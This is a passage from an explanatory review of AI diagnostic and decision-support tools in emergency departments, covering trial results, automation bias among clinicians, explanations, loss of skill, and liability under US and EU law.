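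How researchers grade the models can hide the problem. The most quoted figures from the study by Brodeur and colleagues come from five written cases about how to manage a patient, on which o1-preview scored a median of 89% and physicians 34%. A critic who writes as allenlimd points out, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, that the marking scheme gave points for each correct item and deducted none for unnecessary or wrong tests. Such a scheme favours a model that lists everything over a doctor who names only the two steps that matter. The emergency experiment limited everyone to five diagnoses, so it was less open to this objection.

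*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) instead requires the model to gather its own evidence. It uses 9,302 real visits for chest pain from MIMIC-IV, a research database of Beth Israel records. The model starts with what was known on arrival, chooses tests, reads the results, and decides whether to order more or give a diagnosis. Another language model grades the diagnosis using a scheme that physicians helped to calibrate. The best of ten models was right in only about half of the visits, and every model missed between 24% and 45% of the diagnoses that needed urgent treatment.

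These figures are not directly comparable with o1's 67%, which came from lists of five diagnoses for a mixture of complaints. All ten models were open-weight (anyone can download and run them), and such models usually perform worse than the best commercial ones. The figures also do not show how many urgent diagnoses a physician would miss under the same rules. But the test identifies skills that the Boston experiment could not measure, such as choosing evidence and knowing when to stop looking, because the emergency team there had already done both before o1 read the chart.

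### A diagnosis generator in four Swiss departments

In *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025) tested Isabel Pro, an established commercial program, on patients whose doctors were still working out what was wrong. A doctor types in the patient's symptoms and signs, and the program lists conditions that could explain them. In a 2016 review of such programs, based mostly on retrospective studies, Isabel Pro had the highest accuracy, at 89%.

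The trial ran at four emergency departments from June 2022 to June 2023. The researchers chose adults with abdominal pain, an unexplained fever, fainting, or vague symptoms such as weakness, because they expected these patients to be hard to diagnose. They excluded anyone in immediate danger and anyone whom another doctor had sent in with a diagnosis. Each department alternated between periods with and without the program, so the researchers could compare the two within the same department.

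In the periods when the program was in use, a study nurse entered the patient's details and main symptom. A resident took the history, examined the patient, added the findings and read the program's suggestions before deciding on further tests. The nurses reminded residents who forgot, and residents used the program for 93% of the patients in these periods.

About two weeks later, staff who did not know whether a doctor had used the program checked for four signs that the diagnosis might have been poor: death, unplanned medical care, an unexpected move to intensive care within 24 hours, and a diagnosis that had changed since the emergency visit. The main outcome was whether a patient had any of the four.

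| | With Isabel Pro | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 559 | 645 |
| Any of the four signs | 18% | 18% |
| Diagnosis had changed | 7% | 9% |
| Unplanned care within 7 days | 10% | 7% |
| Unplanned care within 14 days | 12% | 11% |
| Only one diagnosis recorded on leaving | 79% | 78% |
| CT scan in the department | 40% | 38% |

The program made no detectable difference to the main outcome (odds ratio 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.30). The interval corresponds to a true rate of about 14% to 23% with the program, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit or harm.

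The outcome was also a rough measure of diagnostic error. When senior physicians reviewed the full records of 50 patients who had one of the four signs, they found a missed opportunity to make the diagnosis in 54%. The others may have come back only because they were still in pain. If the program had prevented a fifth of the missed opportunities among such patients, the main outcome would have fallen from 18% to about 16%, but Hautz and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a fall of five percentage points.

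Of the less prominent results, one was unfavourable to the program and one was favourable. More patients needed unplanned care within seven days when doctors had used the program, but the difference had almost disappeared by day 14. The diagnosis changed less often with the program among women (7% against 13%), but not among men. Hautz and colleagues suggest that women may more often have vague symptoms, which are hard to diagnose. The trial compared so many outcomes that chance could easily have produced both results, and it would be inconsistent to believe one and dismiss the other.

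The last two rows of the table are more informative because they show what the doctors did. When using a program meant to widen their thinking, the doctors recorded about as many alternative diagnoses and ordered about as many scans as before. They may have considered its suggestions and ruled them out, but if so, this seldom led to a different test.

Hautz and colleagues offer several reasons why good results on written cases were not repeated in working departments. A written case contains all the relevant facts, so a doctor can go wrong only by reasoning badly about them. In a real department, a doctor may never ask the crucial question, and the program cannot make up for a finding that nobody typed in. Residents also look after several patients at once and face frequent interruptions. Every resident in the trial discussed the patient with a senior doctor before the patient left, which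 probably caught some errors the program could have caught.

The result may not apply to a doctor working alone at night in a small hospital, who has no such colleague to consult and might gain more from the program. The trial also provides little evidence of how good a list a current language model would produce. But a model that reads the resident's notes would be missing the same information, unless it also questioned the patient.

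### An assistant that doctors stopped opening

*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026) describes a four-week pilot of SHAKED, a decision-support system that uses several language models. The pilot took place in the emergency department of a large specialist hospital, where one of two parallel units could use SHAKED and the other worked as usual. Yesil (2026) reports the figures in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*.

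The study covered 1,138 patients. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. Length of stay was 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter in the unit with SHAKED, but the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.077). Over the four weeks, use of the system fell from 68% to 30%.

Use also fell during each shift. Every additional hour a doctor had been at work multiplied the odds of opening SHAKED by 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). Suppose a doctor has a 50% chance of opening it for a patient at a given moment, which means odds of 1. Four hours later, the odds are

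0.72 × 0.72 × 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.27

and the probability is 0.27 ÷ 1.27, or about 21%. Using the ends of the confidence interval instead gives 13% and 32%, so the decline is steep even on the most favourable estimate.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, which may well contribute, but other things also change during a shift. A doctor eight hours into a shift has more patients whose care is unfinished and may be seeing fewer new ones, and so may have less time for advice and less need of it. To separate these effects, researchers could compare doctors at the same hour on quiet and busy shifts, and count only patients the doctor had just met.

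Fatigue within a shift cannot explain the fall in use over the four weeks either, since doctors presumably worked much the same hours in the last week as in the first. The drop from 68% to 30% cut the odds of use by about 80%, as much as nearly five more hours on shift would. Some of the early use was probably out of curiosity. The doctors may also have learned what SHAKED tended to suggest and found that they already knew it.

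The reviewers' verdict is compatible with this, because advice can be appropriate without being new. "Give antibiotics and repeat the lactate" is good advice for many patients with sepsis, but it does not help a doctor who has just ordered both. A more useful review would have measured how often an output contained something correct that the doctor had not already planned.

The odds that doctors would use SHAKED were about three times as high for radiology consultations (odds ratio 2.98). If this effect and the effect of time on shift multiply, the doctor whose chance of opening SHAKED had fallen to 21% would still have a 44% chance of opening it for a radiology consultation. Doctors well into a shift were apparently still willing to use it when they had a question it could help with.

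### Workload, interface, timing and need

Heavy workload is the most obvious reason why accurate advice might change so little. The doctor has to spend time opening the program and reading its answer for every patient, while perhaps one in ten benefits. This could explain much of the decline with SHAKED. It explains the Swiss result less well, because there the nurses made sure that doctors used the program and it still had no visible effect.

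A poor interface adds to the workload and sometimes keeps advice from reaching doctors. *Bridging the Gap* describes a Canadian emergency department where patients answered questions on a tablet and software summarised their complaint, history and any warning signs. The software could not exchange data properly with the hospital's other systems, so staff had to print the summaries and hand them to the doctors, but they did not always do so.

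Doctors keep using some language models that hospitals have built into the patient record. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a European university hospital that 1,028 people used in the five months after its hospital-wide launch. More than half of the clinicians used it at least weekly, mostly to summarise records, find information or draft notes, tasks they would otherwise have had to do themselves. However, users had 14,910 conversations in total, which is only about three each per month. Emergency departments have also had success with tools that help with a step doctors must take anyway. In one study that Saleem and colleagues reviewed, predictive text almost eliminated scan requests in unstructured free text.

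Diagnostic advice is hard to time well. Hautz and colleagues provided the program's advice early, straight after the examination, because doctors form their first ideas quickly and then interpret later findings in the light of them. In an earlier study, Isabel Pro improved the lists of possible diagnoses made by 190 students and doctors more when they used it early. But those participants were working through written cases without interruptions, and Hautz and colleagues leave open which moment is best in a real department. In Born and colleagues' review of emergency department systems, unprompted advice more often had the intended effect once the doctor had a working diagnosis. The Boston results suggest a real dilemma for diagnostic software, because the model's lead was greatest at triage, when staff have least time to read a list, and had nearly vanished by admission, at least against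 the better physician.

Doctors may not take up a better answer even when they have time, a working interface and a clear question. Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview with results from earlier experiments on written cases. In one of these, on six diagnostic cases, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, and physicians with only their usual resources scored 74%. Access to GPT-4 hardly helped, even without the fatigue and crowding of a working department. On the cases about managing patients, physicians with GPT-4 scored 41%, about the same as GPT-4 alone (42%), while physicians without it scored 34%. So doctors can sometimes use such advice, but its accuracy doesn't guarantee that they will.

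The most underrated explanation is probably that doctors often don't need the help. A list of diagnoses can help only when the doctor has missed the right one, and each further requirement reduces the number of patients who could benefit. The third row of the table uses o1's result at triage, and the other percentages are invented.

| | Patients |
|---|---|
| Patients seen | 1,000 |
| The doctor misses the diagnosis (10%) | 100 |
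| The software lists it (67%) | 67 |
| The doctor opens the software (50%) | 34 |
| The doctor recognises the right suggestion (50%) | 17 |

If use falls to 30%, the last figure drops to 10. It would probably be lower in practice, because the patients doctors misdiagnose are likely to be difficult for the software too. For some of the rest, the correct diagnosis would not change the treatment. A benefit to one patient in a hundred may be well worth having, but a trial of 1,200 patients would be very unlikely to detect it, and a doctor who opens the program for every patient would rarely see it help.

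Rodman's idea of a second set of eyes could avoid part of this problem. He told Narang that the most obvious use for these models is to detect when a doctor may be going in the wrong direction. The software would read every chart in the background and interrupt only when its diagnosis differed from the doctor's. Nobody would have to open it, and it would take up none of the doctor's time when the diagnoses matched.

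It would also raise false alarms. Suppose again that doctors are wrong about 100 patients in 1,000, and that the software flags every patient whose recorded diagnosis is missing from its own list of five. At admission, o1's list lacked the final diagnosis for 18.4% of patients. At that rate, the software would wrongly flag about 166 of the 900 patients whom the doctors had diagnosed correctly, and it could correctly flag at most 100. More than half of its warnings would be false, though that is still a smaller share than for the Epic sepsis alerts. The true figure depends on whether the model and the doctors tend to err on the same patients. A hospital could measure it by running the software for a few months without showing doctors the warnings, then checking the flagged diagnoses against what the patients turned out to have.

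## Responsibility when the advice is wrong

Nearly every system described so far leaves the final decision to a clinician, and developers usually count that as a safeguard. The safeguard works only if the clinician notices when the advice is wrong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that a second reader improves safety only if it does not fail on the same cases as the first. If a doctor mistakes a clot in the lung for pneumonia and the software makes the same error, its advice does not help and may make the doctor more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

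### Do clinicians catch errors?

Researchers can test for automation bias by giving clinicians wrong advice about cases with known answers. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an early experiment of this kind in *JAMA* in 2023. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part. According to *The Hospitalist*, each read nine accounts of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

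Clinicians working unaided were right about 73% of the time. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and predictions from these lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. On these figures, software that behaved like a biased model for one patient in five, and like the accurate one for the rest, would leave overall accuracy about the same as with no software.

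Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. That group put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. Both groups received the same advice on the other three cases, so most of the loss probably fell on the three with errors. If all of it did, accuracy on those three was almost 29 percentage points lower. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison,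 so the training may still have helped.

Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms, in which wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave the radiologists good reason to trust the rest, just as hospital software that is usually right gives its users good reason to trust it.

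Doctors would make some of the same errors as the software even without seeing its advice, because a misleading case can lead both to the same wrong answer. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors reached the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 29 of 51 cases when they could see its suggestion and in 19 of 47 when they could not. The difference could be due to chance.

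The experimenters also decided how often the advice would be wrong, so their results do not show whether a real tool does more harm than good. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* gives a better idea of the balance. Residents read X-rays with and without AI, and the AI corrected their diagnosis for 4.1% of patients and led them to abandon a correct one for 1.5%. A hospital would be right to use such software, but it would still have to explain that decision to the parents of the 15 in every 1,000 children whose diagnosis the software made worse.

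### Wrong advice that doctors improved

Doctors can accept some parts of a recommendation and reject others. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 US critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with complicated sepsis. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible plan beforehand. The AI system had looked better overall on past records than the doctors who treated those patients, but it did badly on the cases in this study.

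| Advice shown | Optimal choices | If doctors had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a single AI recommendation did far better than the recommendation alone. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a similar plan, such as the same drug with a little less fluid. One doctor wrote that the AI "made me spend more time thinking about the patient". However, their lead over unaided doctors could be due to chance (P = 0.077), and they also showed automation bias. They chose the exact plan the AI recommended 18.8 percentage points more often than unaided doctors did, and this increase did not clearly differ between good and bad advice.

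These doctors may have coped better than Jabbour's participants because they were choosing a dose rather than making a diagnosis. A doctor can adjust a dose that is nearly right, but a diagnosis of pneumonia is not nearly right when the patient has a clot in the lung.

### Software that withholds its answer

Another possible remedy is for the software to withhold its prediction when it is likely to be wrong, as the San Diego sepsis model does with unfamiliar patients. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this on 259 clinicians, again with cases of respiratory failure. Some saw all of the model's predictions, while others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The table covers only the conditions for which the researchers had marked a prediction as potentially harmful.

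| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed a treatment the patient needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Gave a treatment the patient did not need | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions stopped the overtreatment but did not reduce the undertreatment. Participants had confirmed in advance that the message meant neither "yes" nor "no", yet many seem to have taken it as a "no". Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision support and by 2 among those who had, although the second group also included more physicians and more older clinicians.

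This test was generous because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which advice to hide, while software in clinical use can only estimate when its advice is wrong. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a doctor whose software withholds advice will decide as well as a doctor who has no software.

### What explanations do

Showing clinicians why the software reached its answer might help them recognise a bad reason, but it did not restore their accuracy when the model was biased in the 2023 Michigan experiment. Half of the participants saw a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. With the accurate model, clinicians' accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points without the maps and 4.4 with them. With the biased models, the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of patients over 80.

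Results elsewhere are just as mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, 13 of which measured the effect of explanations on performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

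In *Impact of an Evidence-Based Large Language Model (LLM) Diagnostic Decision Support System*, Ahn, Park and colleagues report a Korean trial that randomised 118 doctors with recent emergency department experience to receive AI diagnostic suggestions with a rationale, suggestions without one, or no suggestions. Reviewers scored the doctors' diagnoses from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, and the average was 4.07 with AI and 3.99 without. Showing the rationale made no significant difference to the doctors' trust, satisfaction or willingness to accept the advice. All of the advice was clinically sound, so the trial could not test whether a rationale helps doctors catch errors. Some of the researchers work for the system's developer.

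Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 radiologists 20 cases, with either one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4 or none. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

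But GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%). The advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong. Radiologists also followed a wrong diagnosis about as often when it came with reasoning (30%) as when it came with little or none (25% to 31%), so the reasoning does not seem to have helped them reject errors. They did worse with a list of five possible diagnoses, following a wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so these comparisons are rough.

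Citations should be the best kind of explanation because a doctor can read the source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions. The physicians then saw an AI answer with its sources and judged whether the sources supported it. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI led them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones.

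When doctors had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one seemed to. Chanda and colleagues did not randomise whether a source seemed to support the AI, so harder questions may account for part of the gap. Still, these doctors had looked at the evidence, as a careful user should, and many of them ended up with the wrong answer.

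Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when participants saw explanations as well as predictions, but accuracy did not improve further. Saleem and colleagues note that different explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. They also cite a study of 12 emergency departments in which less experienced clinicians found the software's output harder to interpret, so the people most likely to need an explanation may also find it hardest to use.

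### Trust and loss of skill

Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 acute-care staff at one US health system, 13 of whom worked in emergency departments, and found that 79% worried about overreliance on AI. Three-quarters would trust AI advice about a stable patient on a ward, but only 44% would trust it about an emergency patient whose problem was still unclear. The respondents were judging imagined uses, and the experiments suggest that people who are wary of software in general can still follow it in a particular case.

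Eight of the 11 clinicians interviewed preferred a mock alert that did not mention AI, partly because they were tired of the term, although the mock-ups also differed in other ways. Hospitals should be careful about leaving AI out of alerts, because doctors who do not know that a recommendation came from a model cannot allow for the model's weaknesses.

Loss of skill is a slower problem. One intensive care physician told Darla and colleagues that their examination skills were worse than their predecessors' and that younger colleagues' skills had "eroded even more". This is an impression of a decline that began before AI. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who use a model just to get answers may not learn to produce their own list of diagnoses. That warning is also mostly opinion so far.

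The best-known measurement of how AI use affects doctors' unaided performance comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that after four Polish centres introduced AI, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. The study was not randomised, and the mix of patients may have changed. If the effect is real, it undermines the safeguard of having a person check the software. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that this person may gradually become less able to do so. An emergency department could look for the same effect by testing its staff on simulated patients with the software switched off.

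### One missed diagnosis and four parties

Suppose the weak, breathless woman of 68 has a clot in her lung. The department's software uses her measurements, blood results and notes to estimate an 80% probability of pneumonia and a 2% probability of a clot. Her daughter has mentioned that the patient spent most of the past fortnight in bed with a bad knee, which makes a clot more likely, but nobody typed this in. The patient's X-ray shows a faint shadow. The physician, who has 15 other patients, prescribes antibiotics and sends her home, and she dies two days later.

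The developer trained the software on hospital records that wrongly labelled some discharged patients as free of clots, so the software underestimates the risk in patients who look well enough to leave. The hospital using it has missed three other clots this year and reviewed each as one doctor's mistake.

| | Knew | Could check | Could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | What the daughter said, how the woman looked | Her legs, a blood test, a scan | This decision |
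| Hospital | The three earlier cases | The software's results on its own patients | Whether and how staff use it, and their workload |
| Developer | How it labelled the training data | Accuracy among patients sent home | The model and its warnings |
| Regulator | Whatever the developer submitted | The developer's evidence, reports of harm | Conditions of sale, recalls |

The physician knew the patient best but knew less about the software than the hospital or the developer did, and nothing on the screen could have shown that the 2% came from faulty labels. The hospital had the best chance of finding the pattern because it held both the software's predictions and a list of the clots it had missed, but it had no reason to compare them while it treated each death as an individual failure. The developer may never learn that the patient died unless the hospital reports it.

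The Conversation's *AI in the Emergency Department* (2026) argues that a doctor's power to override a suggestion is not enough to ensure safety, because someone must still choose the tools, look for harm and take responsibility when a tool starts to fail. It also cites a survey in which 16% of UK doctors used AI tools daily in their clinical work. If the physician had pasted the woman's notes into a general chatbot, the hospital might not have known there was software to monitor.

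### When US law treats the software as a device

The FDA regulates medical devices in the United States, including software, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support for health professionals if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG. It must work with medical information about the patient or general medical knowledge, and it must support a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The professional must also be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

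A network that reads ECGs fails the first condition and is always a device. For software that reads notes and blood results, the last condition matters most. Emergency medicine differs from other specialties on this condition because the FDA considers clinicians making time-critical decisions unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. Software intended for such decisions therefore remains a device, even if it explains its advice well. The agency's examples include alarms for sepsis and stroke. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more when they find its output hard to verify, which makes the rule sensible.

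The rule depends on how the developer intends the software to be used. The developer of the program in the woman's case could argue that it is exempt because it is meant to aid unhurried diagnosis, even though the physician used it between two other patients. A general chatbot may fall outside device law altogether if its maker does not offer it for diagnosis.

The FDA revised its guidance in January 2026. The 2022 version expected exempt software to offer a list of options, partly because a single answer might encourage automation bias. Under the revision, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. This policy still excludes time-critical uses.

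The newer experiments partly support this change. A single recommendation led to better decisions about sepsis than a list of options to avoid, and radiologists found wrong advice hardest to reject when it came as a list. The experiments give less support to the condition about independent review. In the Michigan experiment, clinicians followed a model's advice even when heat maps showed them that it relied on the wrong features.

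### Malpractice and mock jurors

A patient who sues a doctor in the United States generally has to prove that the doctor gave worse care than a reasonably competent physician in the same field would have given, and that this caused the injury. These requirements are the same when the doctor has used decision-support software. The woman's family would argue that a competent emergency physician who had heard about two weeks in bed would have tested for a clot. The physician could not defend the decision simply by pointing to the 2%.

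Price, Gerke and Cohen noted in *JAMA* in 2019 that the legal standard of care gives doctors a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. A doctor who gives the usual care is fairly safe from liability even if the software correctly recommended something else, while one who follows unusual advice that turns out to be wrong risks being held liable. As a tool becomes widely used, however, ignoring it may start to look negligent.

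Jurors may judge doctors differently from legal scholars. In a study by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), about 2,000 US adults judged a doctor whose patient was harmed after the doctor accepted or rejected AI advice. Accepting advice to give standard care made the doctor seem more reasonable. Rejecting advice to give unusual care did not help the doctor similarly, so participants did not simply favour doctors who kept to the usual treatment.

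In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors considered the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI, 73% when AI had detected the bleed, and 50% when AI had also missed it. By the same pattern, jurors might have some sympathy for the physician in the invented case, because the software was also wrong. They would probably have been harsher if the software had put the risk of a clot at 30%.

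This gives doctors a legal reason to act on every warning, even though most of the alerts from many systems are false. But the participants read short summaries and did not deliberate as a jury would, and most real claims never reach a jury.

The family could also sue the hospital for choosing or monitoring the software badly. A claim against the developer would be harder. US courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, and the developer could argue that the physician used their own judgement before acting on the program's advice. The developer's contract with the hospital might also make the hospital bear the cost.

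### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk when it is used to evaluate emergency calls, dispatch ambulances or set their priority, or triage emergency patients. It also classes diagnostic software as high-risk if the software is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval. EU device law requires that approval for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A triage program can therefore be high-risk on both grounds and have to satisfy both laws.

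The Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, override it, stop the system and remain aware of automation bias. Hospitals and dispatch centres must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The trial in Pakistan suggests that awareness alone will not achieve much, since its doctors still followed planted errors after 20 hours of training. Authority and time may matter more. Even if a nurse is allowed to override a triage level, having to justify the change in writing during a rush limits their control in practice.

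These duties were due to apply to triage and dispatch systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in medical devices a year later. The "digital omnibus", an amending law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements, because device law already imposes many similar ones.

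The Act does not settle who pays when a patient is harmed. A new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

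This would give the woman's family a much more realistic claim about the faulty labels than they would have in the United States, if the software was new enough. National law would still determine whether the physician or the hospital had been negligent. The Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025.

### Blame and control

Many clinicians object that they are blamed for systems they cannot inspect. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The experiments strengthen the objection, because competent clinicians followed wrong advice at fairly predictable rates and explanations did not reliably stop them. The people who chose the software, set the number of patients per doctor and designed the screen layout had more opportunity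 to prevent these mistakes than the physician on shift.

On the other side, *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* takes from the World Health Organization the principle that the final decision should remain with humans. The strongest reason for it in this case is that only someone at the bedside could have learned about the fortnight in bed. Imposing a duty on the developer would not have put that fact into the record. If the physician could pass responsibility to the software, they would have less reason to ask the daughter anything. A family also needs to speak to a person who can explain what happened, which a manufacturer in another country cannot do.

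Both views are right about part of the case. The physician should answer for not following up what the daughter said, because doing so required no knowledge of the software. It would be unfair to blame the physician for the 2%, which came from the developer's labels, or for the three earlier deaths that the hospital never connected. Dividing responsibility this way requires a record of which version of the software was running, what it displayed and what the clinician entered. Without that record, the clinician's signature is the only evidence, so the clinician will be blamed.

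The argument for holding bedside clinicians responsible weakens as they have less time to decide, and it fails completely if software acts without anyone reviewing the decision. In those cases, the organisation that deployed the software must take responsibility.

A hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the software's errors could measure how often they do by planting wrong advice in simulated cases, as the researchers did. If doctors who are each caring for 15 patients miss half of the planted errors, disciplining the next doctor who misses a real error will not make the department safer.
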